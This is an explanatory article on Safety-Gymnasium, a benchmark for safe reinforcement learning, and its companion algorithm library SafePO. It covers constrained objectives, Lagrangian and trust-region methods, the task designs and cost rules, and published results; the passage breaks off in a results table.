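# Safety-Gymnasium: a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning

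## Constrained reinforcement learning and OpenAI's Safety Gym

Safety-Gymnasium is a collection of simulated robot tasks for testing whether a learning agent can do a job while keeping a separate count of unsafe events below a limit. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced it together with SafePO, a library of 16 training algorithms. The team, mostly at Peking University, presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2023 as a successor to Safety Gym, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2019.

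Both benchmarks are for reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and acts, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. One full run of the task is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return, but this procedure does not prevent the agent from causing harm while it learns. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a robot arm learning to assemble parts, which may begin by flailing at random and could injure people nearby. Safe exploration is the problem of avoiding such harm during training as well as afterwards.

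To measure safety, researchers add a second signal, the cost, which the environment computes separately from the reward. In the simplest case the cost is 1 on any step where something unsafe happens and 0 on every other step. The agent then faces a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a formal problem whose standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every cost } i$$

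Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is the expected total of the $i$-th cost, and $d_i$ is a limit that a person chooses. Theoretical work usually discounts later rewards and costs by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced Safety Gym, instead summed them without discounting over an episode of 1,000 steps, combined all kinds of unsafe event into one cost and set the limit at 25. A policy therefore counts as safe if it does something unsafe on an average of no more than 25 steps per episode.

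Because the limit applies to average cost, a policy with zero cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth meets it exactly. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that expected-cost limits treat rare, severe events as equal to frequent, mild ones. The CMDP framework also allows stricter limits. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability that total cost passes some threshold, limits on the average cost over the worst outcomes, and separate limits for every state, but their benchmark experiments used expected cost.

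### The case for a separate cost

Instead of using a constraint, an engineer could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an unsafe event occurs. Ray and colleagues argue against this because nobody can know in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. They add that even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not ensure safety during training.

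OpenAI illustrates the point with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the fare is high enough, reckless driving can be profitable. Under a constraint, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

Results with a fixed penalty can depend heavily on its weight. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle, with a cost to discourage it from leaving a narrower safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot collected reward but incurred enormous costs. With a weight of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. Any useful weight lay between 1 and 5, and could be found only through training runs.

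Constraints also fit the way safety engineers already write requirements, as hazards a system must avoid. Ray and colleagues note that such requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the hazard further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The limit $d$ marks that point. Multi-objective RL, which also keeps goals separate, has no standard equivalent of this limit.

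Specifying a constraint does not ensure that an agent respects it throughout training. Ray and colleagues say that the CMDP framework does not, by itself, describe how to attain safe exploration. They also point out that standard RL methods that learn without a model of the environment or a memory of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. Whether training is safe thus depends on the algorithm and on how much the agent knows before it starts.

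A more basic objection, from work on AI alignment (the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends), is that constrained RL moves the alignment problem to the cost function without solving it. Reward functions that look right are often wrong, and agents exploit the errors. People also write cost functions by hand and can get them wrong too. If they leave out a dangerous behaviour, the agent has no reason to avoid it.

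Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are not a rival to alignment research. Techniques that infer a reward function from human judgements can also infer a cost function, so constraints are compatible with learning from people. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it should not do makes the safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer to new tasks. For example, a reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a cost for striking a person applies to both. The claim about transfer remained a conjecture. Safety Gym's costs are written by hand, and Ray and colleagues left combining constraints with learned specifications to future work.

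### Two ways to enforce a limit

The Lagrangian method keeps the idea of a penalty and lets the algorithm adjust its size. With a single cost, it works on the objective

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The policy changes so as to raise $L$, while the weight $\lambda$ changes so as to lower it. In practice the algorithm alternates between the two, and after measuring the current cost it sets

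$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. As an illustration with invented numbers, let the limit be 25, the measured cost 65 and the step size 0.01. The excess is 40, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.4 and each unit of cost now weighs more heavily against reward. If the cost later drops to 15, $\lambda$ falls by 0.1.

The weight depends on past costs as well as the current one, so the method reacts slowly. Suppose the cost falls from 65 to 45 to 30. The policy is improving, but $\lambda$ keeps growing because the cost is still above the limit of 25, and by the time the cost reaches the limit the penalty may be far too strong. The agent then becomes overcautious, $\lambda$ shrinks, and the cost can climb again. Achiam and colleagues saw the opposite lag when they used a method of this kind on their circle task. The cost stayed near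 the limit until the robot learned to run, at around the 350th round of training, and then spiked before the weight could catch up. Starting with a very high weight of 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit, but could reduce their return considerably. The policy on which such a method finally settles should satisfy the constraint, but the policies before it are not guaranteed to.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, aims to keep every update within the limit. It carries no weight over from one update to the next and solves a new constrained problem each time. Given the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

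$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[A_r(s,a)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

The advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is how much more return action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the current policy achieves there on average, and $A_c$ is the same quantity for cost. The cost condition requires the current cost plus the predicted change to stay within the limit. The other condition sets a trust region by capping $\bar{D}_{KL}$ at $\delta$, where $\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old ones. CPO needs this cap because it predicts the new policy's return and cost from states that the old policy visited. A policy that acts very differently will end up in other states, so the prediction may be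 badly wrong.

Even an exact solution can overshoot. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The denominator makes this a weak promise when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, again purely for illustration. The permitted overshoot is then about 140, although an agent that incurs a cost of 1 on every single step would reach a discounted total of only 100. With such values the theorem rules nothing out, and any safety that CPO delivers has to come from the update working better in practice than its worst case.

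CPO cannot solve the problem exactly for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so it replaces the reward and cost terms with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one, then solves the simpler problem. This requires multiplying vectors by the inverse of a very large matrix, and CPO approximates these products too. A line search then shortens the proposed step until the estimated cost is within the limit. If no step inside the trust region can satisfy the simplified cost constraint, CPO ignores reward for that update and moves in the direction that reduces cost.

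Errors can enter at each stage. The linear estimate of cost is accurate only near the current policy, and the algorithm calculates everything from a finite sample of behaviour. In the 2019 experiments, a batch for the two simpler robots held 30,000 steps, or only 30 episodes. The line search offers limited protection because it checks the step against estimates from that same sample. Ji and colleagues also attribute occasional bad updates to the linear approximations and the matrix inversion. Both approaches nevertheless remain standard. *CSPO* (2026) lists primal-dual methods, which include the Lagrangian method, and trust-region methods among the main families of safe RL, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO's update.

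### Safety Gym and its results

In 2017, CPO looked better than the primal-dual method Achiam and colleagues compared it with. In tests on running in a circle and gathering apples while avoiding bombs, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while the primal-dual method often over- or under-corrected. But each research group at the time used its own tasks and scoring method. Safety Gym was an attempt to give them a common test.

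Safety Gym's environments combine three robots with three tasks. Point is a simple robot that turns and moves on a flat plane, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The robot must reach a series of goal positions (Goal), press the highlighted button out of several (Button) or push a box to a target (Push). Each of the nine combinations has three levels. Level 0 has no constraint, so researchers can use it to check that an algorithm can learn the task at all. Level 1 adds unsafe elements, such as hazardous areas on the floor or moving objects, and level 2 packs them more densely. That makes 18 constrained environments and 9 unconstrained ones. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

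Ray and colleagues recommended three measures:

- the average return per episode;
- the average cost per episode, which they compare with the limit;
- the cost rate, meaning all the cost incurred since training began, divided by the number of steps taken.

The cost rate measures safe exploration by counting accidents throughout training. An agent that causes a thousand accidents before it learns to avoid them can have an excellent final policy, but those accidents still count towards its cost rate. With a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, a rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode was within the limit. However, a run that alternates between very safe and very unsafe behaviour can have the same cost rate as a steady one, a limitation that "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges. The paper ranks any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that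 respects it, whatever their returns.

They then trained five algorithms on the 18 constrained environments, with three random seeds each. Two were standard methods that ignore cost, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). Two were Lagrangian versions of these, which add the adjustable penalty, and the fifth was CPO. Training lasted 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo. The table gives the averages relative to PPO. A violation of 0 means that the final cost was within the limit, and 1 means that it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO's did.

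| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO kept more than three times as much return as PPO-Lagrangian, but by breaking the limit in nearly all of the environments. The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but gave up most of the return. These results reversed the 2017 finding, and Joshua Achiam, the first author of the CPO paper, was one of the three researchers who reported them. The three researchers attributed the reversal to CPO's approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder than the old ones. They had also left out a learned predictor of failures that CPO used in most of the earlier experiments, but this probably explains little, because CPO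 came close to meeting the limit without it in the 2017 tests.

The averages hide a large difference between robots. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 0.565 of PPO's return at a violation of 0.014. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.0 and its violation only 0.021. A robot that makes no progress on its task has fewer chances to run into anything, so part of the Lagrangian methods' good safety record may reflect failure at the task. CPO with Doggo exceeded the cost limit slightly more than PPO, which ignores cost. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warned that the figures do not show each one's best possible performance. With three seeds per environment, small gaps deserve little weight, but the gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is not small. No algorithm in the comparison earned a high return while reliably staying within the cost limit.

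### Why Safety Gym needed a successor

Safety Gym's software became outdated sooner than the research problems it was built to study. It simulates robots with the MuJoCo physics engine, which it accesses through a separate Python package called mujoco-py. According to PyPI's *Safety-Gymnasium* page, Safety Gym depends on a version of that package from October 2019. Ji and colleagues report that updates and support for mujoco-py ended after 2021, and that the package was hard to install because it needs particular versions of the GCC compiler. It also rendered images slowly on servers without a display, which was a problem for anyone training agents from camera input.

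OpenAI did not fix any of this. It archived Safety Gym and said to expect no further updates, according to the project's README on Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym* page. Researchers who wanted to compare a new algorithm with the 2019 results first had to get abandoned software running. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark directly on MuJoCo, without mujoco-py, and reduced installation to a single command.

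## What the environments ask of an agent

Each score on Safety-Gymnasium consists of an average return and an average cost, and their meaning depends on how the task computes them. In PointGoal, one of the simplest tasks, a small robot has to drive to a marked position on a flat floor, and it incurs a cost if it enters hazardous areas on the way.

### One episode of PointGoal

The agent controls the Point robot with two numbers between −1 and 1. One sets the force that pushes the robot forwards or backwards, and the other sets how fast it turns. Ji and colleagues specify that the agent receives 12 readings about the robot's own motion and heading, three each from an accelerometer, a velocity sensor, a gyroscope and a magnetometer.

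The agent senses its surroundings through simulated lidar. Real lidar measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects, but the default version in Safety-Gymnasium, pseudo lidar, takes the positions of objects straight from the simulator. It divides the circle around the robot into 16 equal slices and produces one number for each. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *BaseTask* page, this number is 0 if the slice is empty and approaches 1 as the nearest object gets closer. With the default range of 3 units, an object 2.7 units away gives a reading of 0.1, and an object 0.3 units away gives 0.9. The goal, the hazards and the vases (fragile objects on the floor) each have their own 16 readings. With the 12 motion readings, the agent receives 60 numbers per step.

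On Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page, the developers argue that because these observations are local, they are closer to what a real robot would have. In PointGoal the restriction has little effect because the arena is small. At level 1 all objects start within a square 3 units wide, so all are in range of a robot at the centre. Pseudo lidar also makes no measurement errors. The task therefore mostly tests movement and planning, and a good score is weak evidence that an agent could cope with real sensors.

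The reward on each step depends on progress towards the goal. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page gives it as

$$r_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t)$$

where $D_t$ is the robot's distance from the goal at step $t$ and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. The robot earns a separate bonus for arriving, which happens when its distance from the centre of the goal is no more than the goal's radius, as the code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* shows. A new goal then appears at a random position while the hazards stay where they are, and the robot carries on until 1,000 steps have passed.

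Over a whole trip, the distance rewards add up to $\beta\,(D_{\text{start}} - D_{\text{end}})$, whatever route the robot takes. A detour around a hazard therefore earns the same distance reward as a straight line through it, but the longer route leaves fewer steps for reaching further goals. An agent that plans short detours well could avoid hazards and lose very little return.

Level 1 of PointGoal has eight hazards and one vase, but hitting the vase incurs no cost. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and the robot incurs a cost for touching a vase or setting it in motion. The area where objects appear also widens from 3 units to 4. In the code of OmniSafe, an algorithm library from the same research group, each hazard has a radius of 0.2 units. At that size, hazards cover about 11% of the area at level 1 and 8% at level 2, so the extra difficulty comes mainly from the vases.

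A researcher's program runs the task by repeatedly passing an action to a function named `step`, which returns six values: the next observation, the reward, the cost, two flags that show whether the episode has ended, and a dictionary of extra information. Gymnasium, the widely used interface on which the benchmark builds, returns only five, omitting the cost. Safety Gym followed the older standard and put the cost in the dictionary, according to the README on Ecosyste.ms. Returning the cost separately makes it harder to overlook. For programs that expect five values, Ji and colleagues supply a converter that moves the cost into the dictionary, so an algorithm such as PPO, which ignores cost, can train on the same task.

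### What a limit of 25 permits

By default, each step has a cost of 0 or 1, so the limit of 25 allows an average of 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode to be unsafe.

The cost counts unsafe steps rather than accidents, so a robot that drives into one hazard and stays there for 25 steps has the same cost as one that clips 25 hazards for one step each. To distinguish these cases, Eckel and colleagues propose measuring the expected maximum number of consecutive unsafe steps. By default, the cost also doesn't depend on how deep the robot goes into a hazard. The formula on Safety-Gymnasium's page about static objects gives a larger cost near the centre of a hazard, but the default setting converts any positive value to 1.

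The 2.5% figure depends on episode length. Safety-Gymnasium's *Formula One* and *Building Button* pages, which describe two of the camera-based tasks, also list 1,000 steps per episode. But each task has its own episode length, and people can add their own tasks. The sample task in the project's README lasts 500 steps, so the same limit would permit 5%.

The amount by which an agent must reduce its cost to meet the limit also varies by task. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, PPO had an average cost of 48 on level 1 of PointGoal and 944 on a task in which a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit. To meet the cost limit of 25, an agent has to roughly halve PPO's cost on PointGoal but cut it by 97% on the running task. A normalised cost of 1.00 represents the same number of unsafe steps on both tasks, but reaching it requires very different changes in behaviour.

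### Robots, tasks and obstacles

The navigation tasks can be run with five robots. Point, Car and Doggo come from Safety Gym, but Ji's team adjusted Point and Car to stop them shaking, so scores with these two may not be exactly comparable with the 2019 results. Racecar and Ant are new. Racecar follows the dynamics of a real model car, and the agent sets the speed of its rear wheels and the angle of its front wheels, up to 45 degrees to either side. The agent must coordinate steering and speed as a human driver does, whereas Point can turn on the spot. Ant has four legs, each with two motors. With Ant or Doggo, the agent must learn to walk before it can make progress on the task.

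Goal, Push and Button also come from Safety Gym. In Push, the agent earns reward both for moving towards the box and for moving the box towards its target. In Button, pressing any of the three wrong buttons incurs a cost at levels 1 and 2. For ten steps after each correct press, all the buttons disappear from the lidar and touching them incurs no cost. Without this grace period, the agent could incur a cost for still touching the button it had correctly pressed.

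Circle, Run and Velocity extend the range of tasks. In Run, the robot starts with a random heading and a set speed and must cross to the opposite side of the map. Run appears in the paper but not in the README's table of supported environments.

Different tasks use different obstacles:

| Obstacle | What it represents | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A dangerous area that the robot can drive through | Being inside it |
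| Vase | A fragile object that can move | Touching or displacing it |
| Pillar | A large fixed cylinder | Touching it |
| Gremlin | An object that moves by itself in a set pattern | Touching it |
| Boundary wall | The edge of the permitted area in Circle | Being on the wrong side of it |

With the default settings, each of these events incurs a cost of 1, whether the robot brushes against a vase or knocks it across the room. An average cost of 20 therefore shows how often something unsafe happened, but not what it was or how much damage it would have done.

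### Circle and Velocity

In Circle, the reward and the cost conflict more directly than in Goal. The robot earns reward for driving around a large circle, but parts of the circle lie outside the permitted area. Ji and colleagues define the two signals as

$$R(s) = \frac{v^{\top}[-y,\ x]}{1 + \bigl|\,\lVert [x,y] \rVert_2 - d\,\bigr|}, \qquad C(s) = \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,|x| > x_{\text{lim}}\,\bigr]$$

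where $(x, y)$ is the robot's position measured from the centre, $v$ is its velocity, $d$ is the radius of the circle and $x_{\text{lim}}$ is the distance from the centre to each wall. The numerator is large when the robot moves quickly anticlockwise and far from the centre. The denominator reduces the reward as the robot strays from the circle. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for an indicator, which is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

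Suppose, for illustration, that the circle has a radius of 1 and the walls stand 0.7 from the centre. A robot moving along the circle at a speed of 1 earns a reward of 1 per step. If it follows the wall at the same speed, the numerator falls to 0.7 and the denominator rises to 1.3 at the point $(0.7, 0)$, so it earns only 0.54. The best safe route runs straight along the walls wherever the circle would leave the permitted area, and the agent earns less reward on these straight parts.

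The walls are only markers that the robot can drive through. Level 1 has two walls and level 2 has four. According to the documentation, the robot incurs a cost when it crosses a wall outwards, but the formula adds a cost for every step it spends outside. The published results fit the formula, since PPO with Racecar had an average cost of 831 on level 2, far more than crossings alone could produce.

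Velocity uses six bodies from the MuJoCo simulator, among them Ant, a two-legged Walker and a Humanoid. They earn more reward by moving faster but must stay below a speed limit. The paper describes the cost in two incompatible ways. Its main text gives the cost as the speed itself, while its appendix gives an indicator:

$$C(s,a) = \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,v(s,a) > v_{\text{limit}}\,\bigr]$$

Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page shows that the cost is an indicator rather than the speed itself. It is 1 on each step above the speed limit and 0 on every other step. The numbers also support this. If the cost were the speed, an Ant running exactly at its limit of 2.6222 would accumulate more than 2,600 in 1,000 steps, and it would have to stand almost still to keep the total below 25.

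The developers set each speed limit at half of the highest speed that PPO reached after a million steps of training. The limits are not based on the speed at which a robot would become dangerous. Reward in these tasks depends largely on speed, and an agent that obeys the limit can run at only about half of PPO's top speed, so a normalised reward of around 0.5 may be close to the best that any safe agent can achieve. On PointGoal, where a detour only takes extra time, an agent with the same score could have much more room to improve.

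The speed limits also changed between the two versions of the tasks. Hopper's roughly doubled, from 0.37315 to 0.7402, and Swimmer's rose almost fivefold, while Humanoid's fell from 2.3475 to 1.4149. Results from the two versions are not comparable, even when papers use the same task name.

### Several controllers in one body

The multi-agent tasks in the paper divide the joints of a single robot among several controllers. In one version of Ant, for example, one controller moves the front legs and another moves the back legs. In another, each leg has its own controller. The eight tasks combine such divisions of Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer, Walker and Humanoid with the speed limits of the Velocity tasks.

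The formal problem is a constrained Markov game. All controllers receive the same reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, which depends on the state $s$ and their joint action $\mathbf{a}$. Each controller $i$ also has its own costs $C^i_j(s, a^i)$, which depend on the state and its own action $a^i$, and each cost has its own limit. The aim is to find the policies that maximize the shared reward while keeping every controller within its limits. The controllers choose their actions separately, so they have to learn to coordinate. For example, the robot may fall if the front legs speed up and the back legs do not.

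This framework can describe teams whose members face different risks, but in the Velocity tasks the controllers mostly share the same risk. Speed is a property of the whole body, so all the controllers exceed the speed limit at the same moment.

The shared reward also means that no controller can gain at another's expense. This excludes many situations in which safety among several agents is difficult, such as two drivers trying to enter the same gap in traffic. Safety-Gymnasium's *Multi Goal* task, which is not in the paper's experiments, includes some of this conflict. Separate robots look for goals of their own colour while avoiding hazards and each other, so their routes can conflict even though they aren't competing for the same goal.

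### Camera input and robot hands

In another group of tasks, the agent receives images from a camera on the robot, with or without the distance to each point. The Building tasks repeat Button, Goal and Push on a construction site, where the robot operates machines, docks at set positions or moves a box. Depending on the task and level, it must avoid other robots, restricted areas, exhaust fans or fuel drums. In Race, it follows a road without straying onto the grass or hitting roadside objects. FormulaOne starts the robot at one of seven checkpoints on a racetrack with barriers and fences.

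Images make the problem harder because the agent must work out where the obstacles are, whereas pseudo lidar gives it that information directly. However, the Building Button page also lists lidar readings for the machines and the goal, so a result on that task is evidence about vision only if the agent learned from the images. Researchers can also give an agent camera input in an ordinary task, as Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page shows for Circle. In the README, Ji and colleagues say the new vision tasks are still being validated with baseline algorithms.

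The remaining tasks run on Isaac Gym, a simulator that uses a graphics processor to run many copies of a task at once. The README by Ji and colleagues lists two for a robot called FreightFranka, which has to close a drawer or pick up an object and place it. Those in the paper all involve two robot hands modelled on the Shadow Hand, a mechanical hand with about as many joints as a human one. In Hand Over, a ball drops near the right hand, which must catch it and throw it to the left hand. The hands cannot move from their positions, so rolling the ball across or passing it directly is impossible. The agent receives 398 numbers on each step and controls 40 joint movements. Its reward is

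$$r_t = \exp\bigl(-0.2\,(\alpha\, d_{p,t} + d_{r,t})\bigr)$$

where $d_{p,t}$ is the distance between the ball and its target, $d_{r,t}$ is the difference in their orientation and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The reward approaches 1 as the ball approaches the target. A harder version, Hand Over Catch, turns one hand upright and lets both hands move, which raises the number of controls to 52.

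The cost in the hand tasks depends on the joints of one forefinger. In Safety Joint, the finger can swing 20 degrees to either side, but the agent incurs a cost of 1 on any step where it swings more than 10. Safety Finger keeps this rule and adds two joints that bend from 0 to 90 degrees and must stay between 22.5 and 67.5. Each joint may use only the middle half of its range. Such a rule could protect a mechanism from wear, but it covers few of the things that could go wrong with a robot hand. For example, dropping the ball lowers the reward but does not affect the cost.

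Users have to download and install the latest versions of the vision and Isaac Gym tasks by hand, rather than with the single installation command. According to the README, the files are too large for PyPI, the standard online repository for Python software.

### Changes from Safety Gym

Ji and colleagues replaced the outdated link to the MuJoCo simulator, and they also list several faults in Safety Gym itself. One is in natural lidar, which traces rays outwards from the robot and is an alternative to pseudo lidar. In Safety Gym these rays could miss objects close to the floor, so an agent might hit something its sensors had not detected. This is a serious fault for a safety test, but it matters only to researchers who choose natural lidar.

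Safety Gym also described its observations inaccurately, listing the range of every sensor reading as minus infinity to plus infinity, even for lidar readings, which always lie between 0 and 1. Safety-Gymnasium gives the true range for lidar. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the old description caused no errors in the environment's behaviour, though it could mislead users.

Safety-Gymnasium's most substantial criticism of Safety Gym is that it reduced every cost to 0 or 1. The paper argues that this discards information about severity, since knocking a vase away at high speed should cost more than nudging it. It also hides how many violations happen at once, because a robot that enters a hazard and hits a vase on the same step still gets a total of 1. Yet Safety-Gymnasium keeps the same rule by default, and researchers have to switch it off to use the graded costs that the paper recommends.

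There is a reasonable case for the default. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recommends costs that record only whether an event occurred, because they make constraints easier to specify. A designer can set the limit by deciding how often the event may happen. With graded costs, a total of 25 could mean one severe collision or many slight ones, so the designer would first have to decide how many slight collisions are as bad as a severe one.

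Ji and colleagues also state that Safety-Gymnasium renders images twice as fast as Safety Gym on an ordinary processor, but they do not report the timings. The gain matters mainly for agents that learn from camera images, since agents that use lidar can train without rendering.

The Safety-Gymnasium paper acknowledges that the benchmark does not cover every kind of constraint, and in particular does not fully include those that matter when robots work alongside people. The nearest equivalent to a person in the navigation tasks is a gremlin, which moves in a fixed pattern and has no intentions for the agent to anticipate. The paper also warns that simulation results may not carry over to complex real-world applications, and it leaves the transfer of trained policies to physical robots for future work. An agent trained with pseudo lidar, for example, has not trained with false or missing readings.

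## SafePO and the authors' experiments

Ji and colleagues describe all 16 algorithms in SafePO as safe RL algorithms, although six do not use the cost signal and serve only as reference points. The other ten are designed to keep cost within a limit.

### How SafePO is built

SafePO keeps most of the code for each algorithm in its own file. To train PPO-Lagrangian, which the paper shortens to PPO-Lag, a researcher runs `ppo_lag.py` and specifies a task and a random seed. According to SafePO's README (*Safe Policy Optimization*), this layout makes each algorithm easy to read without searching the whole library, but it reduces code reuse. A programmer who corrects a step that several algorithms share may have to make the same change in several files.

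The separation is not complete. PKU-Alignment's *Safe Policy Optimization Documentation* (2023) lists five shared modules for logging, storing experience, building neural networks, updating the Lagrangian weight $\lambda$ and creating environments. The logger can plot more than 40 quantities during training, including the variance of the cost and, for Lagrangian methods, $\lambda$. This lets a researcher check whether $\lambda$ had settled by the end of a run or was still fluctuating.

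The 16 algorithms fall into three families:

| Family | One controller | Several controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores cost | PG, NPG, TRPO, PPO | MAPPO, HAPPO |
| Lagrangian | PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, RCPO, CPPO-PID | MAPPO-Lag |
| Constrained update or projection | CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP | MACPO |

PG is the basic policy gradient method. NPG (natural policy gradient) refines it by accounting for how much each update changes the agent's behaviour. RCPO adds a Lagrangian penalty to NPG. MAPPO and HAPPO are versions of PPO for several controllers.

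### Damping the penalty

Control engineers would call the basic Lagrangian update integral control, because $\lambda$ accumulates past excesses of cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, blame it for the swings in cost and replace it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a common engineering device:

$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\bigr)$$

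Here $\Delta$ is the current excess of cost over the limit, and $I$ is the running total of past excesses, which cannot fall below zero. $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last measurement, or zero if the cost fell. The three $K$ values are fixed weights on these terms. SafePO sets $K_P$ to 0.1 and the other two to 0.01.

In the earlier example, the cost falls from 65 to 45 to 30 against a limit of 25. The excesses are 40, 20 and 5, so if $I$ starts at zero, it grows to 40, 60 and 65. The integral term alone would raise $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.65 while the agent was improving. With the proportional term added, $\lambda$ falls from 4.4 to 2.6 to 1.15, so the penalty shrinks before the cost reaches the limit. The derivative term adds to the penalty whenever the cost is rising, even within the limit.

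CPPO-PID is PPO with a PID controller. In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues saw the ordinary method overshoot or oscillate in most environments, and the proportional term damped these swings. A much faster integral update also removed them but reduced the return because the penalty jumped between extremes. Many of their demonstrations used the four-legged Doggo with limits between 50 and 200, looser than SafePO's 25.

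### Projecting an update back to safety

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) proposes PCPO, which splits CPO's single calculation into two steps. The algorithm first improves the reward within the trust region, ignoring cost. If the resulting policy breaks the cost constraint, the algorithm then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies it. "Nearest" can mean the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence or the smallest distance between network parameters, and which works better depends on the task. *CSPO* explains that PCPO uses the same local approximations as CPO, so a policy that passes the approximate test can still exceed the real cost limit.

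FOCOPS, from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020), first finds the best constrained policy, whether or not a neural network can represent it. It then projects that policy onto the set the network can represent by adjusting the network to match it as closely as possible. FOCOPS uses only gradients, so it avoids CPO's large matrix calculations. CUP, from *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), also uses only gradients, but it improves the policy and then projects it onto the safe set, as PCPO does.

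### Several controllers

When several controllers share a body, a change that is safe for one may become unsafe once another has changed too. MACPO deals with this by updating the controllers one after another, and each update takes account of those already made. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the problem that controller $i$ solves as

$$\max_{x_i}\ g_i \cdot x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i + b_i \cdot x_i \le 0, \quad x_i \cdot H_i x_i \le 2\delta$$

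where $x_i$ is the change in the controller's parameters, $g_i$ and $b_i$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $c_i$ is the amount by which the cost now exceeds its limit. The last condition, in which $H_i$ measures how sensitive the policy is to its parameters, is the trust region. This is CPO's approximate problem, solved for each controller in turn.

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) introduced MACPO and MAPPO-Lag. It proves that the ideal MACPO procedure satisfies the constraints at every round of training. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) notes that the practical version loses this guarantee because of sampling errors and approximations. MAPPO-Lag adds an adjustable penalty to MAPPO. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes MAPPO-Lag as easier to implement and faster to compute on most hard tasks, but without a hard guarantee.

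### A check against older code

Before comparing algorithms, Ji and colleagues compared implementations. They ran SafePO and older libraries on ten tasks: level 1 of Goal and Button with Point and Car, and the six single-agent Velocity tasks. Safety Starter Agents is OpenAI's code from 2019. For each implementation they divided the average normalised reward by the average normalised cost:

| Algorithm | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms | Original authors' code |
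|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.17 | – |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.46 | – |
| PPO-Lag | 0.64 | 0.41 | – | – |
| FOCOPS | 0.52 | – | – | 0.39 |

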